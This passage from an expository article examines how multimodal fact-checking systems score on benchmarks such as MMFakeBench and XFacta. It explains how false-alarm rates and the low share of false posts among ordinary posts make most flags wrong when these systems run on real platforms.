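| Qwen 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 59.6% |
| DEFAME with Claude Opus 4.6 | Not applicable | 0.28 | 88.3% |

The best models are correct about 90% of the time when they can search. Rothermel and colleagues consider an error of 0.1 acceptable, but none of the systems gets that low. A system that reversed one verdict in 22 and got the rest exactly right would have an error of 0.18. The same group had designed DEFAME for fact-checking, but its underlying model did slightly worse with it than with a plain search, which fits what happened on MMFakeBench when stronger models arrived.

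Rothermel and colleagues also ran the models without search on claims from 2020 onwards. The average error rose from about 0.6 for claims made before a model's training data ended to more than 0.8 for later claims. Videos, which are harder to check, became more common over those years, but the same rise appeared for text-only claims. This is the most direct evidence that scores on old claims are too high.

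The true claims in this test are a weak point. Fact-checkers seldom publish checks of claims that turn out to be true, and only about 0.3% of the entries yield an acceptable claim. So the researchers had language models rewrite false claims into correct ones until half the claims in each batch were true. These rewritten claims are closer to real life than captions from everyday photographs, but they still aren't true posts that somebody wrote. Other collections of real claims have the same shortage. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) counts 17 supported claims in one recent dataset, AVerImaTeC, and 292 in another, M4FC. With 17 true claims, one mistake changes the measured rate of false alarms by about six percentage points. The paper also points out that fact-checkers have already selected and tidied up the claims in VERITE, COSMOS and VeriTaS, and that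 raw posts are messier.

### When most posts are true

The false-alarm rate matters so much because it applies to every honest post. Nobody knows what share of posts on a given platform is false, but among ordinary posts it must be far below the 70% in MMFakeBench.

The cascade from the discussion of check order, with its invented check rates, illustrates the effect. It wrongly flags about 31% of real items. It catches about 83% of distorted items if the three faults occur in the benchmark's ratio of 3:1:3 and half of the false texts have a generated picture.

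If 50 of 1,000 items are distorted, the cascade flags about 42 of them. It also flags 31% of the 950 real items, or about 296. Only 42 of the 338 flagged items, about 12%, are distorted. The table shows the cascade's results for other shares of distorted items.

| Distorted items per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (as in MMFakeBench) | 582 | 93 | 86% |
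| 500 | 416 | 156 | 73% |
| 50 | 42 | 296 | 12% |
| 10 | 8 | 308 | 3% |

The system is the same in every row. With 50 distorted items, it classifies about 70% of all items correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would get 95% right. An editor who followed up on every flagged post would check eight for each one that turned out to be distorted.

For half of the alarms to be right at that share, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 31% to a little over 4%, with no fewer distortions caught. Each of the three checks would then have to pass about 98.5% of sound material. This goal differs from raising macro-F1, and a system could reach it by missing some difficult fakes. More false alarms would be acceptable in a system that only suggests posts for review than in one that attaches warnings by itself.

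On XFacta, MMD-Agent caught 75.6% of the false posts and wrongly flagged 38.5% of the real ones. If 50 of every 1,000 posts were false, about 9% of its alarms would be right. XFacta's own detector caught 90.4% and wrongly flagged 12.8%, so about 27% of its alarms would be right. Both estimates assume that the rates stay the same on a platform, where true posts come from all sorts of people, whereas XFacta's come from four news organisations.

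None of these tests took place in a newsroom or on a platform's live feed. The closest was a small trial in which Xiao and colleagues ran their detector on 500 posts from June and July 2025. They chose accounts with many followers that often post about controversial topics, and did not know in advance which posts were false. The detector flagged 265 of the 500 and explained each verdict so that human reviewers could check it faster. The trial has no accuracy figure. If the detector had made errors at the same rate as on the test posts, about 52% of the 500 posts would have been false. Either the accounts were very unreliable, or the detector raised more false alarms on their posts than it had on posts from the BBC and CNN.
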